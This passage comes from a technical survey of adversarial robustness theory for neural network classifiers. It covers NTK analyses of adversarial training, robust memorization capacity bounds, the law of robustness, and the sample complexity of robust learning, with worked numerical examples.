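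This argument also covers strong attacks, for which Fu and Wang expect a different endpoint. They reason that if some multipliers grow much faster than others, one eigenvalue in the exponent tends to zero, so the exponential does not vanish. But that eigenvalue is multiplied by a factor that grows without limit, and the product is at least t times the smallest eigenvalue of K.

Within the model, the conclusion is more general than the paper states. Whether it applies to real adversarial training depends on the model's two simplifications.

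The first is the missing boundary. With the input gradient held fixed, the attack moves x_i a distance of |error| · (g_i − 1)/√k_i. For √k_i = 2 and g_i = 3, this distance equals the error, so when the error is 0.01, the attack moves the input by only 0.01. Once the network fits the clean point exactly, the gradient of the loss there is zero, and the attack doesn't move the input at any learning rate. PGD with a fixed radius and a random start still keeps finding bad points nearby.

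Restoring the boundary would not be enough, because the second simplification freezes the input gradients. If the attacker can move a distance ρ and the slope at x_i stays at √k_i, the highest loss in the ball is ½(|error| + ρ√k_i)². Training cannot reduce the slope, so the best it can do is reduce the error at the clean point to zero, as in ordinary training.

Fu and Wang prove that a real network approaches this frozen model, but only in a limit where the input dimension d grows along with the widths, while the number of training points and the training time stay fixed. In this limit the inputs have length of order √d and the attack moves them only a bounded distance, whereas an attack that can change every pixel by 8/255 moves an image by a similar fraction of its length in any dimension. As described in the previous section, the learned function also adds little to the slope of the starting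 function when there are far fewer training points than dimensions, but Fu and Wang's CIFAR-10 experiments had 12,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions. Because the training time is fixed, the theorem alone doesn't justify letting t go to infinity for a network of given width.

Linear regression is a case where both simplifications are unnecessary. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, study a model x·β with a hard radius δ. The attack's effect has an exact formula, so the training loss is the average of

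(|y_i − x_i·β| + δ‖β‖)²

and the model can lower it by reducing either its errors or its slope ‖β‖. For Euclidean attacks, with more parameters than data points, they prove that the shortest β that fits every label is a solution of adversarial training exactly when δ is at most a threshold. This is also the β that gradient descent finds from a zero start in ordinary training. Below the threshold, then, adversarial training ends at the same model as ordinary training, even with a hard radius. Above it, adversarial training has a different solution.

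For example, with 100 inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other and labels ±1, the shortest β that fits them has length 10, so an attack of length 0.1 can change the output by up to 1. The threshold is exactly 0.1, and above it adversarial training returns β = 0, a model that ignores its input. The balls of radius δ around the inputs do not overlap until δ reaches 0.71, but a linear model cannot take advantage of that separation.

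In an experiment with 60 data points, the threshold increased with the number of features, which suggests that overparameterization widens the range of radii in which degeneration occurs. This result applies to attacks measured in the same norm in training and testing. A neural network's output can vary nonlinearly between training points, so the thresholds do not carry over directly. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) develops adversarial training for kernel methods and describes infinitely wide networks and the tangent kernel as a natural extension.

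The degeneration result therefore seems right for small radii and doubtful for large ones. This fits poorly with the CIFAR-10 experiments above, where robust overfitting was mildest at the smallest radius. Degeneration may be complete at 2/255 but reduce robustness only slightly against such a weak attack, or a different mechanism may dominate at 8/255.

### Ordinary training, stopped early or run to the end

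Fu and Wang's theory identifies the endpoint of long training but does not prove that it is fragile. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, by Hou, Peng and Yang, proves fragility for noisy data under ordinary, non-adversarial training in the infinite-width limit.

The n training inputs are random points in the d-dimensional unit cube, and each label is the value of an unknown function f* plus random noise. The measure of success is the adversarial risk, which is the average, over new inputs X and the training data, of the largest squared difference between f*(X) and the trained network's output at any point within distance r of X. At r = 0 this is the usual squared error.

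How low the risk can go depends on how smooth f* is. Suppose that f* lies in the Sobolev space of order s, where a larger s means a smoother function. Hou and colleagues prove that the minimax rate, the best worst-case risk that any method can achieve over such functions of bounded norm, is of order

r^{2min(1,s)} + n^{−2s/(2s+d)}

The second term is the usual error from estimating f* from n noisy points. The first term does not shrink with more data, because f* varies within the ball and the attacker can exploit this even against a perfect estimate. With d = 5, s = 3 and r = 0.05, and ignoring constants, the first term is 0.0025. The second is 0.0066 for n = 10,000 and falls to 0.0025 at about 59,000 points, after which more data brings little improvement.

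A wide ReLU network with at least two hidden layers reaches this rate if s > d/2 and ordinary training stops at time

t* = n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}

The proof splits the adversarial risk into the error at the original input and the amount by which the network's output varies within the ball. Earlier work bounds the first part. For the second, stopping at t* keeps the norm of the trained function bounded in the kernel's function space, and a function with a bounded Sobolev norm varies, in mean square, by at most order r^{2min(1,s)} within a distance r. Early stopping has the same effect here as an explicit penalty on the norm. (The formula for t* requires knowing s. The paper also gives a kernel method that adapts to an unknown s at the cost of a logarithmic factor, but it is not a neural network trained by gradient descent.)

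If training never stops, the network approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, the function with the smallest norm in the kernel's space that passes through every noisy label. The adversarial risk of this function is at least of order log(n·r^d) when the noise is Gaussian and n·r^d, roughly the number of training points in a ball of radius r, goes to infinity. This is because the attacker can move X to the nearby training point with the most misleading label. The risk grows slowly but without limit as data accumulate. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the largest upward error among the training points in the ball is typically about 0.75 for 100 points and 1.16 for 10,000.

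The same bound already applies at any finite time beyond n^{6/d+1}. In the example with d = 5, s = 3 and n = 10,000, the recommended stopping time is about 150 and the bound takes effect after about 6 × 10⁸. The theorems don't determine when between these times the risk starts to rise. Hou and colleagues computed the infinite-width predictor on one-dimensional and five-dimensional synthetic data and on a medical dataset with ten variables. The adversarial risk fell and then rose on all three datasets. It rose sharply on the one-dimensional data and levelled off at a high value on the other two. They also trained a finite network with 100,000 hidden neurons on ten one-dimensional points. The early-stopped network was smooth, while the final one had sharp spikes at the noisy points.

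The lower bound uses only the fact that the function fits the noisy labels exactly, so choosing a different function that also fits them would not help. One such function comes from a tangent kernel modified to add very narrow spikes. Its ordinary test error goes to zero as the amount of data grows, but Hou and colleagues show that its adversarial risk diverges. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, had found a similar conflict between clean accuracy and robustness in linear models. They extended it to two-layer networks in the lazy regime, but under assumptions on f* that, according to Hou and colleagues, effectively reduce the tangent kernel to a linear model.

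### How the two results fit together

In both analyses, training ends at the same kind of function, the tangent-kernel predictor that fits every training label, and both papers recommend stopping before that point. The two results can't be combined to show that adversarial training degenerates into a fragile interpolant, because they rely on incompatible limits. Fu and Wang fix the number of training points and let the input dimension grow, whereas Hou and colleagues fix the dimension and let the number of training points grow. Hou and colleagues also use a paired start, under which Fu and Wang's attack has no effect.

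The two theories also explain different ways a network can lose robustness. In Fu and Wang's, the labels can be free of noise, and the network loses an advantage that the attack gave it. In the other, training involves no attack, and the damage comes from fitting noisy labels where training points are dense. The second mechanism is unlikely to explain robust overfitting on images. In five dimensions, the cube must contain about 60 million training points for a ball of radius 0.05 to contain 100 of them, and images have thousands of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues' check of CIFAR-10 suggests that few images have any close neighbour.

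The minimax result also implies that if early-stopped ordinary training already achieves the best possible rate, adversarial training can improve only the constant in front of it. This is hard to reconcile with image classifiers, where the two kinds of training give very different results. The theorem still allows such a difference, because its constants depend on the dimension d in an unspecified way and its rates describe what happens as n grows with d fixed.

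## Network size needed to fit training data robustly

The convergence proofs need enormous widths because of the proof technique, and a much smaller network may be enough. Other research sets training aside and studies the smallest network that, for some choice of weights, gives the right answer everywhere in the ball around each training point.

Balls are harder to fit than points because an attacker can move an input in d independent directions. Fitting a point doesn't constrain the network's output a short distance away. To fit a ball, the network must keep the same prediction under small movements in every direction, and still change it before the input reaches a ball with a different label.

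### Counting labellings

Gao and colleagues measure this difference with the VC-dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC-dimension 3, because a line can produce any labelling of the corners of a triangle, but no set of four points allows every labelling.

A class that can fit any n points with any labels has VC-dimension at least n. Suppose instead that, for any n points more than 2ρ apart and any labels ±1, the class contains a function that gives the right label on the whole ball of radius ρ around each point. Theorem 6.1 of Gao and colleagues shows that the VC-dimension is then at least of order nd. The proof places n balls so that they fix the labels of nd/2 other points. The version below uses explicit distances from *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025).

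1. Put n/2 cluster centres c_i in a row, 6ρ apart. Around each centre place d points c_i + s·e_j, where e_j is the unit vector along axis j and s is a small distance. Choose any labels for these nd/2 points.
2. In each cluster, let u be the list of its d labels divided by √d, which is a vector of length 1. Centre one ball at c_i + t·u and give it the label +1. Centre another at c_i − t·u and give it the label −1.
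3. Every point in the cluster is at squared distance t² − 2ts/√d + s² from the ball centre that shares its label. For s = t/√d this equals t²(1 − 1/d).
4. Each ball therefore contains all the points with its label if ρ ≥ t√(1 − 1/d), and the two balls do not touch if t > ρ. A value of t slightly above ρ meets both conditions.
5. This makes n disjoint balls. The class contains a function that fits them, and that function gives all nd/2 points their chosen labels. Since the labels were arbitrary, the VC-dimension is at least nd/2.

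In three dimensions, with s = 1, t = √3 and the labels +, −, +, the two balls are centred at (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) relative to the cluster centre. These centres are 3.46 apart, and each of the three points is 1.41 from the centre of the ball with its label. With any radius between 1.41 and 1.73, each ball therefore contains the points with its label and the balls don't overlap. Changing a label moves the balls but not the points.

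For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a four-layer network with O(n) parameters that can fit any n points and has a VC-dimension at most of order n log n. For the CIFAR-10 training set, where n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸ and n log n is about 5.4 × 10⁵, ignoring constants.

### From VC-dimension to parameters

The largest VC-dimension of a ReLU network with p parameters in H layers is of order pH, up to a logarithmic factor. A class that fits n balls therefore needs pH of at least about nd. At a fixed depth, this requires about nd parameters, which for a two-layer network is a width of order n. If the depth can grow as large as p, the condition becomes p² ≥ nd, and √(nd) parameters might be enough, which is about 12,400 for CIFAR-10.

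The same trade-off exists without an attacker, and there the constructions reach the limit. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi et al., 2021) shows that about n/H parameters are enough to fit n points at any depth H up to √n. For 50,000 points, ignoring logarithms, this is about 12,500 parameters with four layers but only 224 with 224 layers. Encoding 50,000 labels in 224 parameters takes more than 200 bits per parameter on average, and the paper proves that such precision is unavoidable. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) shows that width can be traded for depth, but their product must be of order √n, up to logarithms, when the points are not extremely close together.

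*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) combines the VC argument with the bound p² to show that robust fitting needs at least order √(nd) parameters (Theorem 2.3). Theorem 2.2 gives a ReLU network with about nd non-zero weights, up to logarithmic factors, that robustly fits any n points with two classes. The two bounds differ by a factor of √(nd), and the paper leaves open whether the lower bound can be reached.

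### How the radius changes the answer

Let κ be the perturbation radius divided by half the distance between the two closest training points with different labels. At κ = 0 there is no attack. At κ = 1 the perturbation balls around these two points touch, so no continuous function can fit both. Only this ratio matters, because rescaling the first layer's weights offsets any rescaling of the data and radius together.

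The construction above requires κ = ρ/t to be at least √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.99984 for d = 3,072, so the balls must almost touch. Kim and colleagues extend the argument to smaller radii by using fewer points per cluster. They find that a cluster can have at most 1/(1 − κ²) points, rounded down, which is 50 at κ = 0.99 and 5 at κ = 0.9. Below κ = 0.71 the limit is one point, and the VC argument no longer shows that robust fitting needs a larger network than ordinary fitting.

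Attacks on images are usually well below that. κ is about 0.08 for random points when the radius is at Zhang and colleagues' typical upper limit. Li and colleagues' upper bound covers κ below 1/2, but Kim and colleagues could prove √(nd) only for κ almost equal to 1.

At moderate radii, a simpler argument about the first layer gives a stronger bound. Kim and colleagues take the d unit vectors e_j with one label and the origin with another. If the first hidden layer has m < d neurons, its output does not change along at least d − m directions, and some e_j lies within √(m/d) of the subspace those directions span. If √(m/d) is less than κ, an attacker can move e_j and the origin toward each other until they differ only along those directions. The network then gives both points the same output despite their different labels. The first layer therefore needs at least κ²d neurons when n > d, which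 for d = 3,072 is 31 neurons at κ = 0.1 and 768 at κ = 0.5. Each neuron has d input weights, so at κ = 0.1 the first layer alone has more than 90,000 parameters, several times √(nd).

A width of this order is also enough, which can be proved using a random projection. Projecting the data from d to m dimensions shrinks distances between points by a factor of about √(m/d), but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the projected balls can stay disjoint if κ is at most (2/5)√(m/d). At κ = 0.1, this requires 192 dimensions instead of 3,072. The remaining layers then need a width proportional to κ²d and a depth of order n, for a total of about nd²κ⁴ parameters.

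Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, study width alone and use projections to prove that width of order log n is enough when κ is at most of order 1/√d. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, this allows κ up to about 0.001 at width 28. They also prove that at any fixed width below d, the radius a network can handle on every dataset shrinks polynomially as n grows, however deep the network is. The compact networks of Vardi and colleagues have a constant width of 12, so they cannot stay robust at a fixed radius on every dataset as n grows. But the constant in the theorem on fixed width is so large that for 50,000 points it rules out only widths 1 and 2.

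When the balls are extremely small, fitting the data robustly needs no more parameters than fitting it without robustness. Kim and colleagues project the data to about log n dimensions and divide that space into numbered cells, shifted so that each ball lies inside one cell. The network then only has to learn a label for each cell number, which takes about √n parameters by the method of Vardi and colleagues. This construction requires κ ≤ 1/(5n√d), or about 7 × 10⁻⁸ for CIFAR-10. For κ between that value and 1/(5√d), their network misclassifies an arbitrarily small part of some balls. They measure this error at a random point of the ball, so an attacker could still search for the misclassified part.

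Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, handle every κ below 1, for attacks that limit the change to each coordinate separately. Their construction is simple enough to state. With λ the smallest such distance between points with different labels, μ the perturbation radius, and labels 1, 2, 3 and so on, each training point gets a function

E_i(x) = y_i − (y_i/(λ − 2μ)) · Σ_j [ max(|x_j − x_ij| − μ, 0) ]

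where x_j and x_ij are the j-th coordinates of x and x_i. Inside the ball around x_i every term of the sum is zero, so E_i equals y_i. Inside a ball with another label, at least one coordinate differs from x_i by λ − μ or more, so the sum is at least λ − 2μ and E_i is at most zero. The network outputs the largest E_i, or zero if all are negative. It processes the training points one after another, in 2n + 1 layers of width 3d + 1. The weights grow without limit as μ approaches λ/2.

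The table ignores constants and logarithms except in the row for Yu and colleagues. The upper bounds apply to every dataset, and each lower bound means that some dataset requires that many parameters.

| Source | Ratio κ | Bound | With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | below 1/2 | nd non-zero weights suffice | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Li and colleagues | close to 1 | at least √(nd) | 1.2 × 10⁴ |
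| Yu and colleagues | any below 1 | (n − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 non-zero weights suffice | 1.8 × 10⁹ |
| Egosi and colleagues | up to order 1/√d | width log n suffices | width 28 at κ = 0.001 |
| Kim and colleagues | any below 1 | at least (κ²·min(n, d) + 1)d + min(1/√(1 − κ²), √d)·√n | 9.8 × 10⁴ at κ = 0.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | above 1/(5√d) | nd²κ⁴ suffice | 4.7 × 10⁷ at κ = 0.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | up to 1/(5n√d) | √n + d suffice | 3.3 × 10³ at κ = 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

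The rows do not all count parameters the same way. Kim and colleagues include weights that are zero, as one would when storing a dense network, but Li and Yu do not. With zeros included, Yu and colleagues' network has about 8.5 × 10¹² parameters instead of 1.8 × 10⁹. At κ = 0.1, Kim and colleagues' upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of almost 500. Their bounds match up to logarithmic factors when the input dimension is at least about as large as the number of points, which is not the case for CIFAR-10.

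### The law of robustness

All these lower bounds rest on specially built datasets. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound for typical random data. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the largest ratio of a change in output to the corresponding change in input. A function with Lip(f) = 2 can change by at most 0.1 when the input moves by 0.05.

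They make three assumptions.

- **A smooth parametrization.** The model has p parameters of at most polynomial size, and a small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly.
- **Isoperimetry.** On random inputs, any function with Lipschitz constant Lip stays within about Lip/√d of its mean, with Gaussian tails. Uniform points on a sphere have this property, and so do Gaussian points of length about 1. Mixtures of such distributions are also allowed.
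- **Label noise.** The labels have an average variance σ² > 0 that the inputs cannot explain.

Then, with high probability over the training set, every function in the class with mean squared training error at most σ² − ε satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms.

The argument is short when the labels are random signs and the fit is exact. The values of a function f chosen before the data are drawn concentrate around a single number, so either the set where f = +1 or the set where f = −1 has probability at most about exp(−d/Lip²). About half of the n labels have each sign, so the chance that f fits all of them is about exp(−nd/Lip²). Similar parameters give similar functions, so about e^p functions (up to logarithms in the exponent) are enough to represent the whole class. The chance that any of them fits is then at most exp(p − nd/Lip²), which is tiny unless Lip²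 is at least about nd/p.

Bubeck and Sellke show that if f fits the training data only approximately, but with error below σ², it must correlate with the noise in the labels. The same concentration argument bounds the probability of this correlation.

With p = n, just enough parameters to fit n labels, the bound is √d, or about 55 for d = 3,072. A function this steep can change from +1 to −1 over a distance of 0.036, while the inputs have length about 1. With 10 million parameters and 50,000 training points, the bound falls to 3.9. It reaches 1 at p = nd, about 150 million parameters.

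Bubeck and Sellke also show that the rate is essentially the best possible. Their construction places a smooth bump of height y_i around each training point. Random points in high dimension are far apart, so the bumps don't overlap and the slope stays bounded. Storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. Projecting the data to p/n dimensions first saves parameters but multiplies distances by √(p/(nd)), so the bumps have to be steeper by a factor of √(nd/p), which matches the bound.

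Depth affects the law much as it affects the VC argument. For networks with H layers and bounded weights, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is √(nd/(Hp)), so keeping the Lipschitz constant O(1) requires Hp to be at least about nd. The factor H disappears, up to logarithms, if the product of the layers' norms is polynomially bounded.

A network can have a large Lipschitz constant and still resist attacks on its training data. The constant is the maximum slope over all inputs, so a steep rise halfway between two training points increases it without making either point vulnerable. Yu and colleagues' network is perfectly robust at its chosen radius, yet its slope between balls grows without limit as that radius approaches λ/2. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even when the average squared length of its gradient is exponentially small. The law therefore limits smoothness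 over all inputs, and such smoothness is a stronger property than fitting the balls around the training points.

The bound does not apply to a model whose training error stops falling at the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke link this to Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping preserves robustness.

They also compare the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a comparison they call highly speculative. If the digits effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions, then nd is between 10⁶ and 10⁷. In the experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% near 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% near 3 × 10⁶. The orders of magnitude are close, but the experiments measured accuracy on test images against per-pixel attacks, whereas the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance.

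### Later versions of the law

Much of the later work removes assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, covers arbitrary distributions on a bounded set. The bound then drops to order √(n/p), so the factor √d comes entirely from isoperimetry. The paper also proves a bound of order n^{1/d} that holds for any number of parameters. With 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, n^{1/d} is 1.004, so this bound matters only for low-dimensional data. *Does Order Matter* (2026), by More, Das and colleagues, obtains the same order n^{1/d} starting from the gap between robust training and test loss.

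The limit on weight size is necessary for three-layer networks, as Bubeck and Sellke prove, but not for two-layer networks. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves a bound of order √(n/m) for width m, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured this. Shmalo also constructs a ReLU network of width 2n that fits well-separated high-dimensional data with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Together, these results show that the required width for two layers is of order n, up to a logarithmic factor.

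Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extends the law to inputs with heavier tails, to uneven mixtures, to vector-valued outputs and to inputs that form a Markov chain. Peter's constants are explicit, which makes it possible to check the example with p = n. The guaranteed Lipschitz constant is

(ε/512)·√(nd/(cQ))

where c is 1 for Gaussian inputs and Q is at least 3.9p. Since ε is at most 1 for labels between −1 and 1, this is below 0.06 for d = 3,072, nowhere near 55. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, but the figure of 55 describes how the bound scales and is not a proven minimum for CIFAR-10.

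### Existence is not training

The lower bounds hold however one finds the weights, so they apply to adversarial training. The upper bounds only establish that suitable weights exist. Yu and colleagues construct such weights directly from the training data, using a network with 100,001 layers for 50,000 images, and nothing suggests that gradient descent would find them from a random start. Egosi and colleagues also separate their results on what a network can represent from results on optimization.

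Finding the weights can be hard even when they exist. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with two layers and two hidden neurons can robustly fit a given dataset. This is a worst-case result for tiny networks, and theorists have no comparable result for wide ones. In *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) show that networks that minimize the ordinary training loss, without an attack, can have low robust accuracy on the data distribution if fitting the balls around the training points takes a much larger network than fitting the points.

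For two-layer networks, the width sufficient for a robust network to exist is far smaller than the width needed to prove that training finds one. Shmalo's network for 50,000 well-separated points has 100,000 neurons, but the convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which covers gradient descent, requires a width with thousands of digits.

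## Network size needed for robustness on unseen data

A network with low robust test error must correctly classify the whole ball around nearly every input from the data distribution, not only the balls around the n training points. Li and colleagues showed that about nd weights are enough to fit the training set robustly, but they also prove that unseen data can require a network exponentially large in the input dimension d, even when a linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly.

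### A robust classifier exists whenever the classes are separated

Let A be the set of possible inputs with label +1 and B the set with label −1, both inside the unit cube. Suppose every point of A is at least 2s from every point of B. As in the previous section, κ is the perturbation radius divided by s, and it is below 1. Define

f*(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B))

This function is +1 on A, −1 on B, and positive wherever A is the nearer class. If an attacker moves a point of either class by less than s, the point stays nearer to its own class, so f* has zero robust test error for every distribution on the two classes. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/s. For example, if A is the single number 0 and B is the single number 1, then s = 0.5 and f* falls in a straight line from +1 to −1 with slope −2.

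Yang and colleagues observed in 2020 that the classes in real datasets tend to be much farther apart than the usual perturbation radius. They concluded that robust classification is not inherently hard and blamed the training algorithms. Li and colleagues ask instead whether a network of reasonable size can represent a function like f*.

A network whose size is exponential in the input dimension d can be robust on unseen data. After an attack of radius κs, f* still has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1 − κ, so any approximation with error below 1 − κ is also robust. A network can approximate f* this closely by dividing the cube into cells so small that f* barely changes within each one, which takes about ((1 − κ)s)^(−d) weights (Theorem 3.3).

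If the only assumption is that the classes are separated, exponential size is also necessary, even without an attack. A grid with spacing 2s has about (1/(2s))^d points, and every labelling of them gives two separated classes. A family of networks that can fit every labelling must therefore have a VC-dimension of at least (1/(2s))^d, which requires about (1/(2s))^(d/2) weights (Theorem 3.4). Since ordinary networks classify real images well, Li and colleagues then consider classes that are easy to tell apart without an attack.

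### Linearly separable classes

In Theorem 4.3, small networks fail under attack even though a hyperplane separates the classes. In the proof below, the size of an attack is the largest change to any coordinate. A similar construction works for Euclidean distance.

1. On the plane where the last coordinate is 1/2, place a grid with K positions along each of the other d − 1 axes, where K is 1/(2s) rounded down. The grid has G = K^(d−1) positions, at least 2s apart.
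2. Choose any labelling φ of the positions with +1 and −1. Put one data point at height κs above each position labelled +1, and one at the same distance below each position labelled −1. The plane separates the two classes perfectly.
3. An attacker with radius κs can push every data point onto its grid position. A robust classifier must therefore output φ at the grid positions, where the last coordinate no longer gives the label away.
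4. Suppose that for every φ, some network with at most M weights has a robust error of at most 10%. Each of the 2^G labellings then agrees with the output of some network on at least 90% of the positions. One output pattern can be that close to only about 2^(0.47G) labellings, so the networks must produce at least 2^(0.53G) different patterns.
5. Sauer's lemma limits how many patterns a class with a given VC-dimension can produce on G points. For 2^(0.53G) patterns, the VC-dimension must be at least about 0.12G.
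6. Every network with M weights fits inside one larger network with M³ weights, whose VC-dimension is at most about M⁶. So M must be at least about G^(1/6), or K^((d−1)/6).

Steps 4 and 5 use the counting argument from the same paper's proof for manifolds, which is shorter than the one Li and colleagues give for this case. The argument works for any robust error below 50%, with a constant smaller than 0.12, so a small network does little better than guessing for the worst φ.

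Theorem 4.5 extends the result beyond ReLU networks to any family of models whose VC-dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without an attack, a linear classifier with d + 1 parameters is enough, and an efficient algorithm can learn it to error β from about d/β² examples.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Images may occupy only a small part of the cube. Li and colleagues cite an experiment that compressed the 784 pixels of MNIST digits to about 10 numbers. They model such data as lying on a smooth k-dimensional surface, or manifold, with k much smaller than d.

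Their upper bound (Theorem 5.5) again uses a network that approximates f*. The construction covers the manifold with small patches, projects each patch to about k·log d dimensions while nearly preserving distances, approximates f* there, and combines the approximations. The exponent in the upper bound is then about k·log d instead of d. Their lower bound (Theorem 5.8) has exponent k/2.

The table gives the values of all five bounds for d = 784, k = 10, a separation of 2s = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, ignoring constants.

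| Assumption on the classes | Number of weights | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated | ((1 − κ)s)^(−d) suffices | 10¹²⁵⁶ |
| Separated | (2s)^(−d/2) necessary, even without an attack | 10³⁹² |
| Linearly separable | (2s)^(−(d−1)/6) necessary | 10¹³⁰ |
| On a k-dimensional manifold | ((1 − κ)s/√d)^(−k·log d) suffices | 10²⁰³ |
| On a k-dimensional manifold | (2s√(d/k))^(−k/2) necessary | 2 |

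For data like MNIST, the manifold bounds are consistent with almost any network size. The upper bound covers only attacks that stay on the manifold, but a real attacker can change pixels in ways that don't occur in natural images. The lower bound's proof spreads separated points over the manifold and labels them arbitrarily, and fitting those labels is just as hard without an attacker. So for low-dimensional data, the paper does not show that robustness requires a larger network than ordinary accuracy does.

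### Does the lower bound apply to real images?

Li and colleagues conjecture that the widely observed drop in robust test accuracy comes from the limited expressive power of practical networks, not from the training algorithms. This fits the common practice of using larger models for adversarial training.

Theorem 4.3 shows that for each network size below the bound, there is a linearly separable pair of classes that no network of that size can classify robustly. It does not imply that a particular dataset, such as CIFAR-10, is among these hard cases, so it is weaker support for the claim that robustness on unseen data requires large networks.

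A counting argument shows that almost every labelling φ is hard, but it doesn't construct a hard one. Claude Shannon used the same kind of argument to show that almost every Boolean function of n inputs needs an exponentially large circuit. Most of the functions people want to compute don't need one. Similarly, if φ on the grid above is +1 at every position in the left half and −1 in the right half, a single threshold on the first coordinate is perfectly robust, although the geometry of the data is otherwise unchanged.

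The theorem also fixes the radius κ before the data. The bound doesn't weaken as κ shrinks, because the construction moves the data points closer to the plane to match. For a fixed dataset, by contrast, the linear classifier is robust once the radius is smaller than the distance from the data to the plane.

Li and colleagues' result assumes only that the classes are separated, and they acknowledge that additional structure in real data might make robust classification possible. Human vision suggests that it does, since people easily recognize attacked images with a brain of roughly 10¹⁴ connections, far fewer than the 10¹³⁰ weights in the table. Theorists have also proved that networks of moderate size become robust on some structured distributions.

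A lack of expressive power cannot explain robust overfitting either. The networks that Rice and colleagues trained were more robust partway through training than at the end, so they could represent a better classifier than their final one. Training on extra images lowered the error below what early stopping alone achieved, which suggests that a shortage of data is at least part of the problem.

### Too little data

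A learner with limited data would fail on the hard distributions of Theorem 4.3 even if it could use a network of any size. For a random φ, the labels at grid positions outside the training set are coin flips, so the learner's answers there are wrong half the time. An attacker can push a new point onto its grid position. With K = 10 and d = 784 there are 10⁷⁸³ positions, so nearly every new point belongs to one outside the training set.

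Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already proposed that a shortage of data could explain poor robustness on unseen images. Their network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly under attack, but its test accuracy was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% on clean images.

The theoretical model has two Gaussian clouds, one for each label. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ + σg, where θ is an unknown d-dimensional vector of norm √d, g is standard Gaussian noise, and σ is of order d^(1/4). A simple learner averages y_i x_i over the n training examples to get an estimate w of θ, and predicts the sign of w·x.

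Suppose that d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. With one training example, the score y(w·x) of a new input averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so fewer than 0.01% of clean inputs are misclassified. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Because w comes from one noisy example, those absolute values average about 4.1, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200 and more than half of all inputs are misclassified. With ten examples, the average absolute value falls to about 1.5, the attack lowers the score by only 3,800, and the classifier is robust.

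One example is generally enough for ordinary accuracy in this model, while robustness at a fixed per-coordinate budget b takes about b²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm, whatever model it uses, can reduce this number by more than a logarithmic factor. After n examples, the best estimate of each entry of θ is about √n/σ in size. If every entry of the estimate is within the attacker's budget, the attacker can subtract the estimate from the input. What remains looks the same for both classes, so the robust error is close to 1/2.

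The amount of extra data a classifier needs to be robust depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, where each coordinate matches a class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 before the linear step undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar rounding layer sharply reduced the data that a robust MNIST network needed.

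Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into ordinary error and instability, which is how often some perturbation within the ball changes the prediction. Instability can be measured without labels, so with enough unlabelled inputs, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

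However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove for both of these data models that extra examples can widen the gap in clean test error between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers before eventually narrowing it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can improve the robust models' own clean accuracy, lower it, or make it fall and then recover.

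### Robust learning in the worst case

Suppose a class of classifiers with VC-dimension v contains one that is perfectly robust on the data distribution. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently prove that about v/ε examples are enough to reach a robust test error of ε, whatever the perturbation sets are. Ordinary learning also needs about v/ε examples in the worst case, so in this sense robustness requires no extra examples, which seems to contradict Schmidt and colleagues.

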